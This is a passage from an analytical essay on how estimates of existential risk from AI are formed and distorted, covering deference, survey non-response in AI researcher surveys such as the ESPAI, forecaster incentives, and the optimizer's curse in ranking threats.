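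The Zurich and calorie tasks also took minutes, and participants exchanged numbers without arguments. Existential risk researchers argue for years, know each other's reputations and may share an employer. Their discussions could be more useful than the experimental ones because they include arguments, or less useful because reputations influence them. Nobody has mapped who influences whom in the field, but if a few famous authors have far more readers than everyone else, the field resembles Becker's centralised networks more than his equal ones.

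In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds with their 272 experts. They argue that the method reduces conformity and the influence of status, and resolves disagreements that arise only because people have understood a definition differently. Anonymity should reduce deference to well-known experts, but the panel's average can still act as an anchor.

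### The debate over deference

Deference means giving weight to other people's credences because they may know something you don't. If ten people have equally good and independent evidence, each should give their own estimate only a tenth of the weight. Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, argued for a strong form of deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), in which people generally follow the consensus of the relevant experts and treat their own view as one more opinion.

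People may defer too little. The economist Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled data from laboratory versions of the cascade model and found that participants often stuck with their own evidence even when they would have earned more by following others. This makes cascades less likely, but it also means that people ignore useful information from others.

Yudkowsky attacked strong modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that institutions sometimes reward experts for the wrong things, and that an outsider can notice. Although he is not an economist, he had believed that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and he thought later events had proved him right. Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can tell when they are in such a situation. Critics of extinction estimates will not find out within a few years whether they were right, although a critic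 of a central bank may.

It is also unclear whom to defer to. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave much lower estimates than the Summit's attendees did, although the questions differed. To choose between the two groups, people have to judge whether the attendees know more or were more worried to begin with, and deference was supposed to spare them that judgment.

Deference is useful for making decisions but distorts survey results. Suppose a biologist would put the risk from AI at 2% from her own reading of the evidence, but settles on 10% because colleagues she trusts say 20%. Acting on 10% may well be sensible. But a survey that records her 10% alongside her colleagues' 20% counts their view again and leaves out her own estimate of 2%. Many effective altruists therefore distinguish an "independent impression", here 2%, from an all-things-considered belief, here 10%, but surveys seldom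 ask for both.

### The disagreement that remains

Specialists' estimates differ too much for deference and anchoring to be overwhelming. titotal reports a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Answers at the Summit also varied widely, even though the attendees had received the same memos. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters in the XPT, "neither side materially moved the other's views."

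This wide spread is good evidence against the idea that everyone has copied Ord or anyone else. It is much weaker evidence that their errors are independent, because it can't reveal a mistake that they all share. If the same bad argument had led every attendee at the Summit to double their odds, the distances between their estimates in log-odds would not have changed.

People in a smaller circle can also agree closely while the wider community stays divided, which may partly explain the gap between MIRI and OpenAI respondents in Rob Bensinger's survey.

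Estimators may not know how much disagreement there is. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Someone who defers to a consensus they have overestimated will give a higher estimate than the real consensus would justify.

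## Who answers expert surveys

Consensus in a field is hard to measure because many experts never answer surveys. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A survey team finds addresses for 800 of them, 120 reply, and 100 of those answer the question about extinction. The other 900 are missing for three reasons. The team had no address for 200, so they were outside the sampling frame, the list of people who could receive an invitation. Another 680 were invited but never replied, which statisticians call unit non-response. The last 20 replied but skipped the question, which is called item non-response.

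The ESPAI, AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, is a good place to study these gaps because its organisers have published a lot about how they recruit respondents. It is also the source of the 5% median for AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) found unchanged since 2016.

The latest wave took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the mean estimate for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 18%, and that about a tenth of those invited took part.

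| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | about 10% | 10% |

The response rate has fallen with every wave, so the results depend more and more on how closely the people who reply resemble those who don't.

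### Who gets an invitation

For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. The 2,778 people who answered were 15% of those with working addresses, or about 13% of all the people named.

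This frame leaves out company researchers whose employers keep their work secret, safety researchers who publish mainly on forums, and anyone who gave up AI research because it frightened them. It includes students with a single paper on image recognition who may know little about AI's long-term effects. Some of these choices probably raise the average estimate and others lower it. Before 2023 the survey covered only two of the six venues, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from those two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The choice among top venues therefore seems to matter little, but this comparison doesn't cover people who publish at none of them.

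Other surveys of "AI experts" start from quite different lists. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sampled from everyone who posted a preprint in four AI-related categories between 2020 and early 2024, including scientists who apply AI in other fields. The survey team invited 99,516 of these 165,226 authors at random.

Saeri and colleagues chose a much narrower group for their Delphi study. Of their 272 experts, 98.9% had worked on AI risk for at least two years and 84.9% had produced at least three substantial works. Selecting for that experience favours people who already worry about AI, but only 46% of the panel claimed expertise in AI systems pursuing their own goals, so the panel was not made up of people who worry about extinction. It was also very Western. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe,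 and five were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

Surveys about nuclear weapons have the same problem. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar published the answers of 85 specialists in security and weapons proliferation, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29%. Even if everyone the office approached had replied, the average would still have come from people who had chosen to work on the danger.

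### A vague invitation and fifty dollars

People who worry about human extinction will be the keenest to answer a survey advertised as being about it. Grace and colleagues therefore kept their 2023 email invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk. They sent an announcement, the invitation and four reminders, and closed the survey after less than three weeks. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

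Some recipients could still have guessed, because the email linked to earlier waves and AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community. Katja Grace answers this and other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ. In 2022 she sent early invitations under various logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and every combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email. But if MIRI's name had attracted many worried people, she would probably have noticed.

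Payment can attract people who have no interest in the subject. To test this, Grace and colleagues randomly selected two groups, each with 5% of the addresses. They offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The response rate in the paid group was so much higher that the researchers then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group.

The offer was randomized, so this is good evidence that payment raises the response rate. It is weaker evidence that payment makes the sample more representative, since $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at an AI company. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the results, made a similar point. The commenter thought the survey was more likely to over-represent academics and junior employees than people with particular opinions, and did not think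 the 15% response rate undermined the main conclusions very seriously.

O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents and sent two reminders. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, but the first counts everyone who started the survey and the second counts only those in the final analysis. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the final analysis (4.3%), which excluded anyone who had not ticked the consent box.

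Grace compares the last of these with her own 15%, which counts everyone who entered any answer. Counting only people who finished is fairer, and the ESPAI's rate is still higher, at 14% versus 5.3%. Payment probably explains some of the difference, but the two teams also contacted different populations and sent different numbers of reminders.

### Skipped questions

A common complaint about the ESPAI is that only a small fraction of respondents answered the question about extinction. This is a misreading. To keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording, the organisers randomly gave each person one of three versions:

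| What the 2023 respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The three groups add up to 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who took part, though reading only the last row would give the impression that three quarters of the respondents avoided the question. A separate question about the long-run effects of AI, which included "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction among the options, got 2,704 answers, or 97%.

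Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Respondents were randomly assigned one version of the question, so the difference came from the wording, not from self-selection.

Grace also calculates how much skipped questions could have biased the median answer on extinction. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the last page. Suppose the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median, so skipped questions cannot have produced the result.

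A bigger worry is that some experts read the questions and then refuse to take part, so the results leave out their considered opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions adopted the viewpoint of people who worry about existential risk.

Grace's figures can be used to estimate how much people like Dietterich could change the results. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, or roughly 490 people in 2023. On the question about long-run effects, 38% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, and 58% put it at 5% or more. If all 490 had answered below 5%, these shares would have been 32% and 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%.

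This is an extreme assumption. The people who left saw at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction, and many probably left because they were busy. But the result excludes anyone who recognised the survey and deleted the email unopened.

### The people who never reply

In 2023, 85% of the people with working addresses never answered, and critics often treat this figure as enough to dismiss the survey. It isn't, because the damage also depends on how different the missing people are. For an average, the error is:

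(1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The mean answer to the most widely asked extinction question was 16.2%. If the 85% of researchers who did not respond would have averaged 10%, the survey mean is too high by 0.85 × 6.2, or 5.3 percentage points, and the mean for all researchers is about 10.9%. If non-respondents would have averaged the same as respondents, the error is zero, however low the response rate.

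Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2009 survey of life scientists about biosecurity had a response rate of 15.7%. A normal rate is a good reply to the charge that the team did a poor job, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, since the other surveys may be biased too.

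The possible error is easier to judge for a share of respondents than for a mean. Suppose concerned researchers respond r times as often as the rest. If s is the share of respondents who are concerned, the true share among all researchers is

s / (s + r(1 − s))

On the log-odds scale, this simply subtracts ln r from the observed value. Here is what happens if 40% of respondents are concerned:

| How much more often concerned people respond (r) | True share who are concerned |
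|---|---|
| Two thirds as often | 50% |
| Equally often | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 6% |

The larger values of r are rather unlikely. With an overall response rate of 15%, an r of 3 means that 33% of concerned researchers replied, compared with 11% of the others. An r of 10 means that about 96% of concerned researchers replied, and few surveys of busy people get a response rate close to that.

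Without any assumption about r, we can infer very little from the survey about all researchers. At a 15% response rate, the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance make up about 6% of everyone invited (0.38 × 0.15). The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondents agree with them, to 91%, if all of them do. The median could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, because 85% of those invited did not respond.

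The limits separate what the answers establish from what depends on a judgment about the non-respondents, so they are useful even though nobody thinks that all the non-respondents agree with one another. Anyone who says that about 38% of AI researchers hold this view is assuming that r is close to 1.

### Evidence about the silent majority

The organisers can look up non-respondents' backgrounds, but they can't ask them what they think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, 2025) reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

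Women were an exception, responding at about 66% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about 10% of the invited researchers were women, so their share of the sample fell only to about 6.6%. Even if the share of women who were concerned was 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, correcting the imbalance would change the overall share by less than one percentage point.

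People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment than other respondents, so including more of them would raise the survey's overall estimate.

These checks are reassuring about sex and education, but concern about AI may have little to do with either. Two men who studied at the same university and publish at the same conference can disagree completely about extinction risk, and comparing their backgrounds would not show whether the more worried one is more likely to answer a survey.

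Grace therefore looked at how interested respondents were in the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Nearly all AI safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample. If everyone in that 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 38% to 31%.

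Grace has also asked people why they declined. In 2024 the organisers included a link for explanations, and 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace suggests that such opinions might account for about 10% of non-response, though she thinks even that is unlikely. At the 2023 response rate, this would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of these people put the chance below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall to 35% and the median would stay at 5%. Twelve people are far too few to estimate the real figure, especially since they were the ones willing to explain why they declined.

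### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought about smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they badly wanted to warn people about AI.

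This is a strong reply to the claim that committed campaigners produced the 5%, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds of selection. For example, two researchers who have never thought about extinction might receive the same email about the future of AI progress. One feels vaguely uneasy about how fast the technology is moving, so opens the email and answers the survey. The other thinks such speculation is silly and deletes it. Both would count as having thought "very little", but the median includes only the uneasy researcher's answer.

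The test also can't detect whether well-informed sceptics are missing. Dietterich, for example, would hardly have ticked "very little" when asked how much he had thought about the topic. If experts like him refuse surveys more often than equally well-informed people who are worried, estimates from the respondents who have thought most will be too high. Those respondents do give somewhat higher estimates than the others. Studying the topic may have raised their estimates, or they may have studied it because they were already worried, but the absence of well-informed sceptics could also explain the difference.

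A median can also hide differences between groups, because people tend to answer in round numbers. It is exactly 5% when more than half of a group answer 5% or higher and fewer than half answer above 5%. Two groups could therefore both have a median of 5% even if 20% of one and 45% of the other answered 10% or more.

Someone who has barely considered a question may write 5% to mean "unlikely". Grace doubts that many people with a tiny probability in mind do this. A person whose estimate was one in a million and who wanted to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. She thinks many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but changing them would not affect the median.

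### A survey that found little concern

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which some readers might count as concern about existential risk.

These results are compatible with the ESPAI's, though they look very different. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Both surveys also found that most researchers are optimistic. In O'Donovan's, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

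O'Donovan and colleagues object to the ESPAI's approach as well as its numbers. They point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Researchers who think it meaningless to put a number on extinction have a good reason not to answer, and correcting the average for non-response can't represent their view, because they reject any numerical estimate.

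An open-ended question avoids this problem but is easy to leave blank. Of the 4,260 people in O'Donovan's final sample, 3,718 answered it and about 13% did not, compared with 3% to 5% who skipped the ESPAI's extinction questions. Those 3,718 people were fewer than 4% of the researchers invited. Without assumptions about the rest, the true share of invited researchers who worry most about existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. A critic who rejects the ESPAI because of its response rate can't consistently rely on O'Donovan's 3% figure.

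### From 5% to 10%

The doubling of the ESPAI median between 2023 and 2024 may overstate how much concern grew, because respondents favor round numbers, which makes the median prone to jump. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents already answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the extinction question. The median was 5% where that share was below half and 10% where it was above, so a shift of a few percentage points was enough to double it. The mean rose much less, from about 16.6% across the three versions to 18%.

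A small change in who replied could have had the same effect. Suppose 45% of all researchers would answer 10% or more. If those researchers respond 1.22 times as often as everyone else, they make up half of the respondents. A difference of that size is quite possible, since the response rate fell from 15% to about 10% between the two waves. Researchers may also have become more worried as AI improved, and the two medians are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

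The same caution applies to a survey that made news in November 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress.

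Opinion may well have shifted over three eventful years. But the questions differed, and uneven response rates could also have contributed to the increase. If the true share were still 35%, supporters of a slowdown would need to respond only about 1.9 times as often as other researchers to make up half of the sample. To judge how much of the increase is real, readers need to know whom the organisers invited, what the invitation told them and how many replied.

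## Which estimates get made public and repeated

The existential risk estimates in books, interviews and news stories are only those that one person chose to state and others chose to repeat. Those choices can bias the public record even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. Unlike people who don't reply to a survey, the people whose estimates never reached the public can't be counted.

### People who give no number

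Many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival refuse to state a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest defence of this refusal in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Anyone who can do neither has to offer a personal judgment and ask people to trust it. Extinction from AI has no similar past events and no established theory, so they regard all the published probabilities as guesses and think governments should not base policy on them.

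They come close to giving a number only once, when they discuss Lina Khan's claim to be an optimist with an estimate of 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which would put their limit for optimists near 0.015%. Because that limit defines optimism rather than estimating the risk, someone compiling a list of estimates would have nothing to enter for them. Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, which the person compiling the list would have to convert into a number or leave out.

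The effect on a list depends on how people summarise it. Suppose five people publish estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, while three others, who would have said one in a million, say nothing:

| Summary | Five published estimates | All eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17% | 11% |
| Median | 10% | 3% |
| Average of the log-odds | 9.8% | 0.14% |

Including the missing sceptics barely changes the mean, but it lowers the log-odds average by a factor of 70. One in a million is not an absurd guess at what a sceptic might say, given that in 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million.

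It would be wrong to assume that everyone who refuses to give an estimate would give a tiny probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the question has no well-founded answer, which is different from having a low answer and keeping it private. Worried people sometimes leave out numbers too, as Jacob Coxon did when he accused AI executives of hiding their fears. If such people would privately say 40%, leaving out their estimates lowers the published average. Doubters seem more likely to object to giving estimates at all, so refusals probably raise the average overall, but nobody appears to have counted them on each side.

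### Rewards for standing out

Forecasters who do give numbers may gain more from a distinctive forecast than from an accurate one. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a contest in which many economists forecast the same quantity and the closest wins. Each knows the general expectation and has some private evidence.

Suppose economists are competing for a forecasting prize. Everyone expects growth of 2%, but one economist's own evidence points to 6%. If that evidence is as reliable as the shared expectation, the economist's honest forecast is halfway between them, at 4%. But the other forecasts cluster around 2%, so a winner far from 2% shares the prize with fewer people. Forecasting slightly above 4% reduces the economist's accuracy only a little and removes some competition.

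The model gives the exact size of the exaggeration. If r is the reliability of the private evidence relative to the general expectation, an honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of r/(1 + r). In the contest, the weight is

(√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

When r is 1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the economist forecasts 4.5%. When r is 0.25, the weight nearly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.39. Exaggeration is therefore proportionally greatest where people know least, which is worrying for a subject like extinction.

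However, the contest can push forecasts in either direction. An economist whose evidence points below 2% will exaggerate downwards. This competition spreads estimates out, and the public record becomes gloomier only if people then repeat the higher estimates of risk more often, which they might do because the media favour bad news.

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed, and has no special knowledge of their own talent, should stay closer to the general expectation if clients assume forecasts are honest. However, the studies they review mostly find that forecasters exaggerate. The clearest evidence comes from stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings, although some economists have questioned how statistically reliable such findings are.

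Similar incentives apply to probabilities. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler argued in a 2007 paper that forecasters who want to beat one another will rationally state extreme probabilities, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site.

A forecasting contest can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to award the prize. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) discusses forecasters whose evaluation counts more under some outcomes than others. Extinction is an extreme case, because a forecast of it counts only if extinction doesn't happen. Someone who cared only about their reputation in 2100 should therefore say 0%. Any incentive to give a high number has to come from attention today or from success with other forecasts that people can check sooner.

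### Why a correct alarm can be a bad sign

Forecasters often become known for an earlier warning that proved right. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hint predict them often and are sometimes right.

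Suppose a market crashes in five years out of a hundred. A careful forecaster warns of a crash in four of those hundred years and is right twice. An alarmist warns in forty and is right four times. A journalist who looks after each crash for people who predicted it will find the alarmist after four of the five crashes and the careful forecaster after two. But over the century the alarmist made 37 mistakes (36 false alarms and one missed crash), and the careful forecaster made five.

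Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Economists who had correctly predicted extremely good or bad outcomes tended to be less accurate overall, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions*. She has warned that forecasting awards could go to "a procession of cranks," according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

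Judging forecasts only after disasters can make a deliberately bad method look better than a good one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. The extremist's average error was about four times larger across all outcomes (2.51 versus 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 versus 1.35).

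In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 political experts over about two decades. The better known an expert was, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be. One likely reason is that journalists want confident guests with a simple story, while the experts who did best tended to qualify their claims and draw on several competing ideas.

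These findings justify some suspicion of people who became authorities on extinction through one spectacular success, such as warning of a pandemic in 2019. They are much less relevant to someone with a long record of accurate forecasts. They also do not imply that fame favours pessimists, because Tetlock's result was about confidence and accuracy, and confident optimists appeal to television programmes just as much.

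Even a complete track record may not show that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the better forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the other under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

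Total scores are a poor way to detect whether a forecaster overestimates small probabilities. A check limited to low forecasts would catch the problem fairly quickly. If someone accurately gave a thousand unrelated events a 1% chance each, the chance that none of them would happen is about 1 in 23,000. It is harder to find a thousand rare events that require the same skill as judging an AI catastrophe.

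### Why the top of a ranking is usually too high

Choosing the highest of several estimates can overstate the true value even if nobody wants attention. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose an analyst compares three projects, all worth exactly zero, using estimates whose random errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because choosing the highest estimate also selects the highest error.

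The same thing happens when people rank dangers. The threat ranked first may be the worst or the most exaggerated, and it is usually a bit of both.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to work out how large the effect is for existential risk. The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw true risks for 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. Its exponent is 2 and its floor is 1 in 10 million, so only a tenth of the threats exceed 1 in a million and only a hundredth exceed 1 in 100,000.
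2. Multiply each true risk by a random error. The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
3. Rank the estimates and compare the highest with that threat's true risk.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. The top threat typically seems to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, but its true risk is around one in a million.

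titotal based the size of the errors on how widely experts' answers differ. The power law comes from dangers such as earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, whose severity often follows one. titotal admits that this is a weak analogy, since it compares small earthquakes with large ones, whereas a ranking of existential risks compares earthquakes with wars.

### How much depends on the assumptions

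titotal's 60,000-fold overestimate comes almost entirely from assuming errors much larger than the differences between the true risks. The true risks have a standard deviation of about 0.43 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for the errors. Because variances add, errors account for about 96% of the variance in the estimates. If all 100 threats were equally dangerous, so that chance alone determined the ranking, the top estimate would typically be about 80,000 times too high, not much worse than titotal's result.

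The model's starting assumptions also make large risks very unlikely. The largest true risk among the 100 is typically about 1 in 70,000, and the chance that any of them reaches 1% is about 1 in 1,000. In the model, a researcher who correctly identified a 5% risk would look exactly like one who had made a huge mistake. Jack_S, a commenter on the post, objected that the model excludes serious threats by assumption and gives researchers no way to learn from evidence.

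titotal chose the floor so that the top estimates would resemble published ones. Raising it would multiply the true and estimated risks equally, at least until estimates hit 100%, so the floor has little effect on the size of the overestimate. The spread of the true risks is much more important. Toby Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million and the risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000. These two natural hazards alone differ by a factor of 100, nearly as much as the largest and smallest of titotal's 100 threats typically do.

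titotal tested several changes. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rises to about a million. Ord listed only ten, but titotal counts every danger that somebody considered and dismissed, since a different error could have put it on the list. Each reduction of one order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors lowers the overestimate by a factor of roughly 100. If estimators underrate every threat by a factor of 1,000, the top estimate is still too high by more than a factor of ten.

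Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought that the narrow range of true risks and the wide range of errors fully explained the result, though he conceded that he had little evidence for smaller errors. In reply, titotal lowered the exponent to 1.5, which spreads out the true risks, and cut the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. These modest changes to two uncertain assumptions reduced the median overestimate from a factor of 60,000 to a little over 100, which is still a serious error.

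A simpler version of the model shows how the two assumptions interact. If the true risks also follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with standard deviation t, and the errors have standard deviation s, the top estimate among 100 is typically too high by 2.46 × s²/√(s² + t²) orders of magnitude. (The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.46 standard deviations above the mean.) Ignoring the ceiling at 100%, this gives the following overestimates:

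| Spread of the true risks (t) | Errors of 0.5 orders of magnitude | Errors of 1 | Errors of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 9 times | 180 times | 65,000 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 55 times | 25,000 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 13 times | 3,000 times |

The top estimate is too high in every cell, so titotal is right about the direction of the error. The size of the error could be anything from a factor of two to tens of thousands, and nobody has the data to identify the right cell. Analysts who compare charities can use past trials to see how much programmes differ and shrink a surprising result accordingly, but no such record exists for extinction threats.

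Pooling several people's estimates also reduces the error. If 50 people have errors of two orders of magnitude with a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the overestimate in the first row falls from a factor of 65,000 to about 2,000. If their errors were independent, the overestimate would be a factor of less than 3.

New, independent estimates of the same threat can partly test whether an estimate ranked highest because of a chance error. If it did, the new estimates should be lower, just as a surprising result in genetics often shrinks when another laboratory repeats the study. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10. The superforecasters in the XPT later gave a median of 0.38%, which is 26 times lower, although they were estimating extinction alone. AI researchers have given medians of 5% to 10%, and none of these estimates is close to 60,000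 times lower than Ord's.

titotal's answer is that later estimators were not independent, because a small and closely connected community chose AI as its main concern early on and passed its error to everyone else. Jack_S finds it hard to believe that such an error could have spread to people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came to the subject from a different intellectual background. Anchoring and deference probably did keep some of the later numbers close to the earlier ones. But to preserve an error of 60,000 times, they would have had to overwhelm nearly everything that later estimators knew about AI.

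If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers the top one without changing the order, so the same threat still deserves the most attention. The order can change if some estimates are noisier than others. titotal simulated 50 well-studied threats with errors of one order of magnitude and 50 speculative ones with errors of two, drawing the true risks for both groups from the same power law. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-studied one but was actually about four times less dangerous.

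Ord rated AI as 100 times more dangerous than nuclear war, but titotal suggests that Ord could consistently conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk if he thinks his AI estimate is much less certain. This would follow only if Ord had no reason, before making his estimates, to expect either risk to be greater. Someone who already had good grounds for thinking that a new and poorly understood technology is more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone should adjust the estimates less.

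GiveWell, which evaluates charities, divided its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for existential risk researchers who had made a similar adjustment for lack of evidence and found none.

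## Why people outside the field may misjudge catastrophe

Specialists' estimates may be too high because of who becomes a specialist, but people who worry about extinction can reply that everyone else's may be too low, because people are bad at judging dangers that nobody has experienced.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew on decades of psychology to argue that people may misjudge catastrophic risks. One of his examples is a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods that keep people cautious. People then take fewer precautions, and a rare large flood does far more damage. Yudkowsky thought people might similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

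He also warned readers against taking too much pleasure in accusing others of bias. Any uncomfortable truth will look like the product of some psychological error, he argued, so critics should show that a claim is factually wrong before blaming it on bias.

### Normalcy bias and disaster warnings

Normalcy bias is the assumption that things will go on as usual, even after a warning that they won't. In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. The US National Weather Service then interviewed nearly 100 people and found that most had not taken shelter at the first warning, usually a siren. Most looked for confirmation first, for example by going outside to check the sky.

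People are slower to react to signs of danger when those around them seem calm. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When two of the experimenters' assistants sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% of participants reported it. Yudkowsky suggested that people may react to existential risks in the same way, each taking comfort from everyone else's apparent calm.

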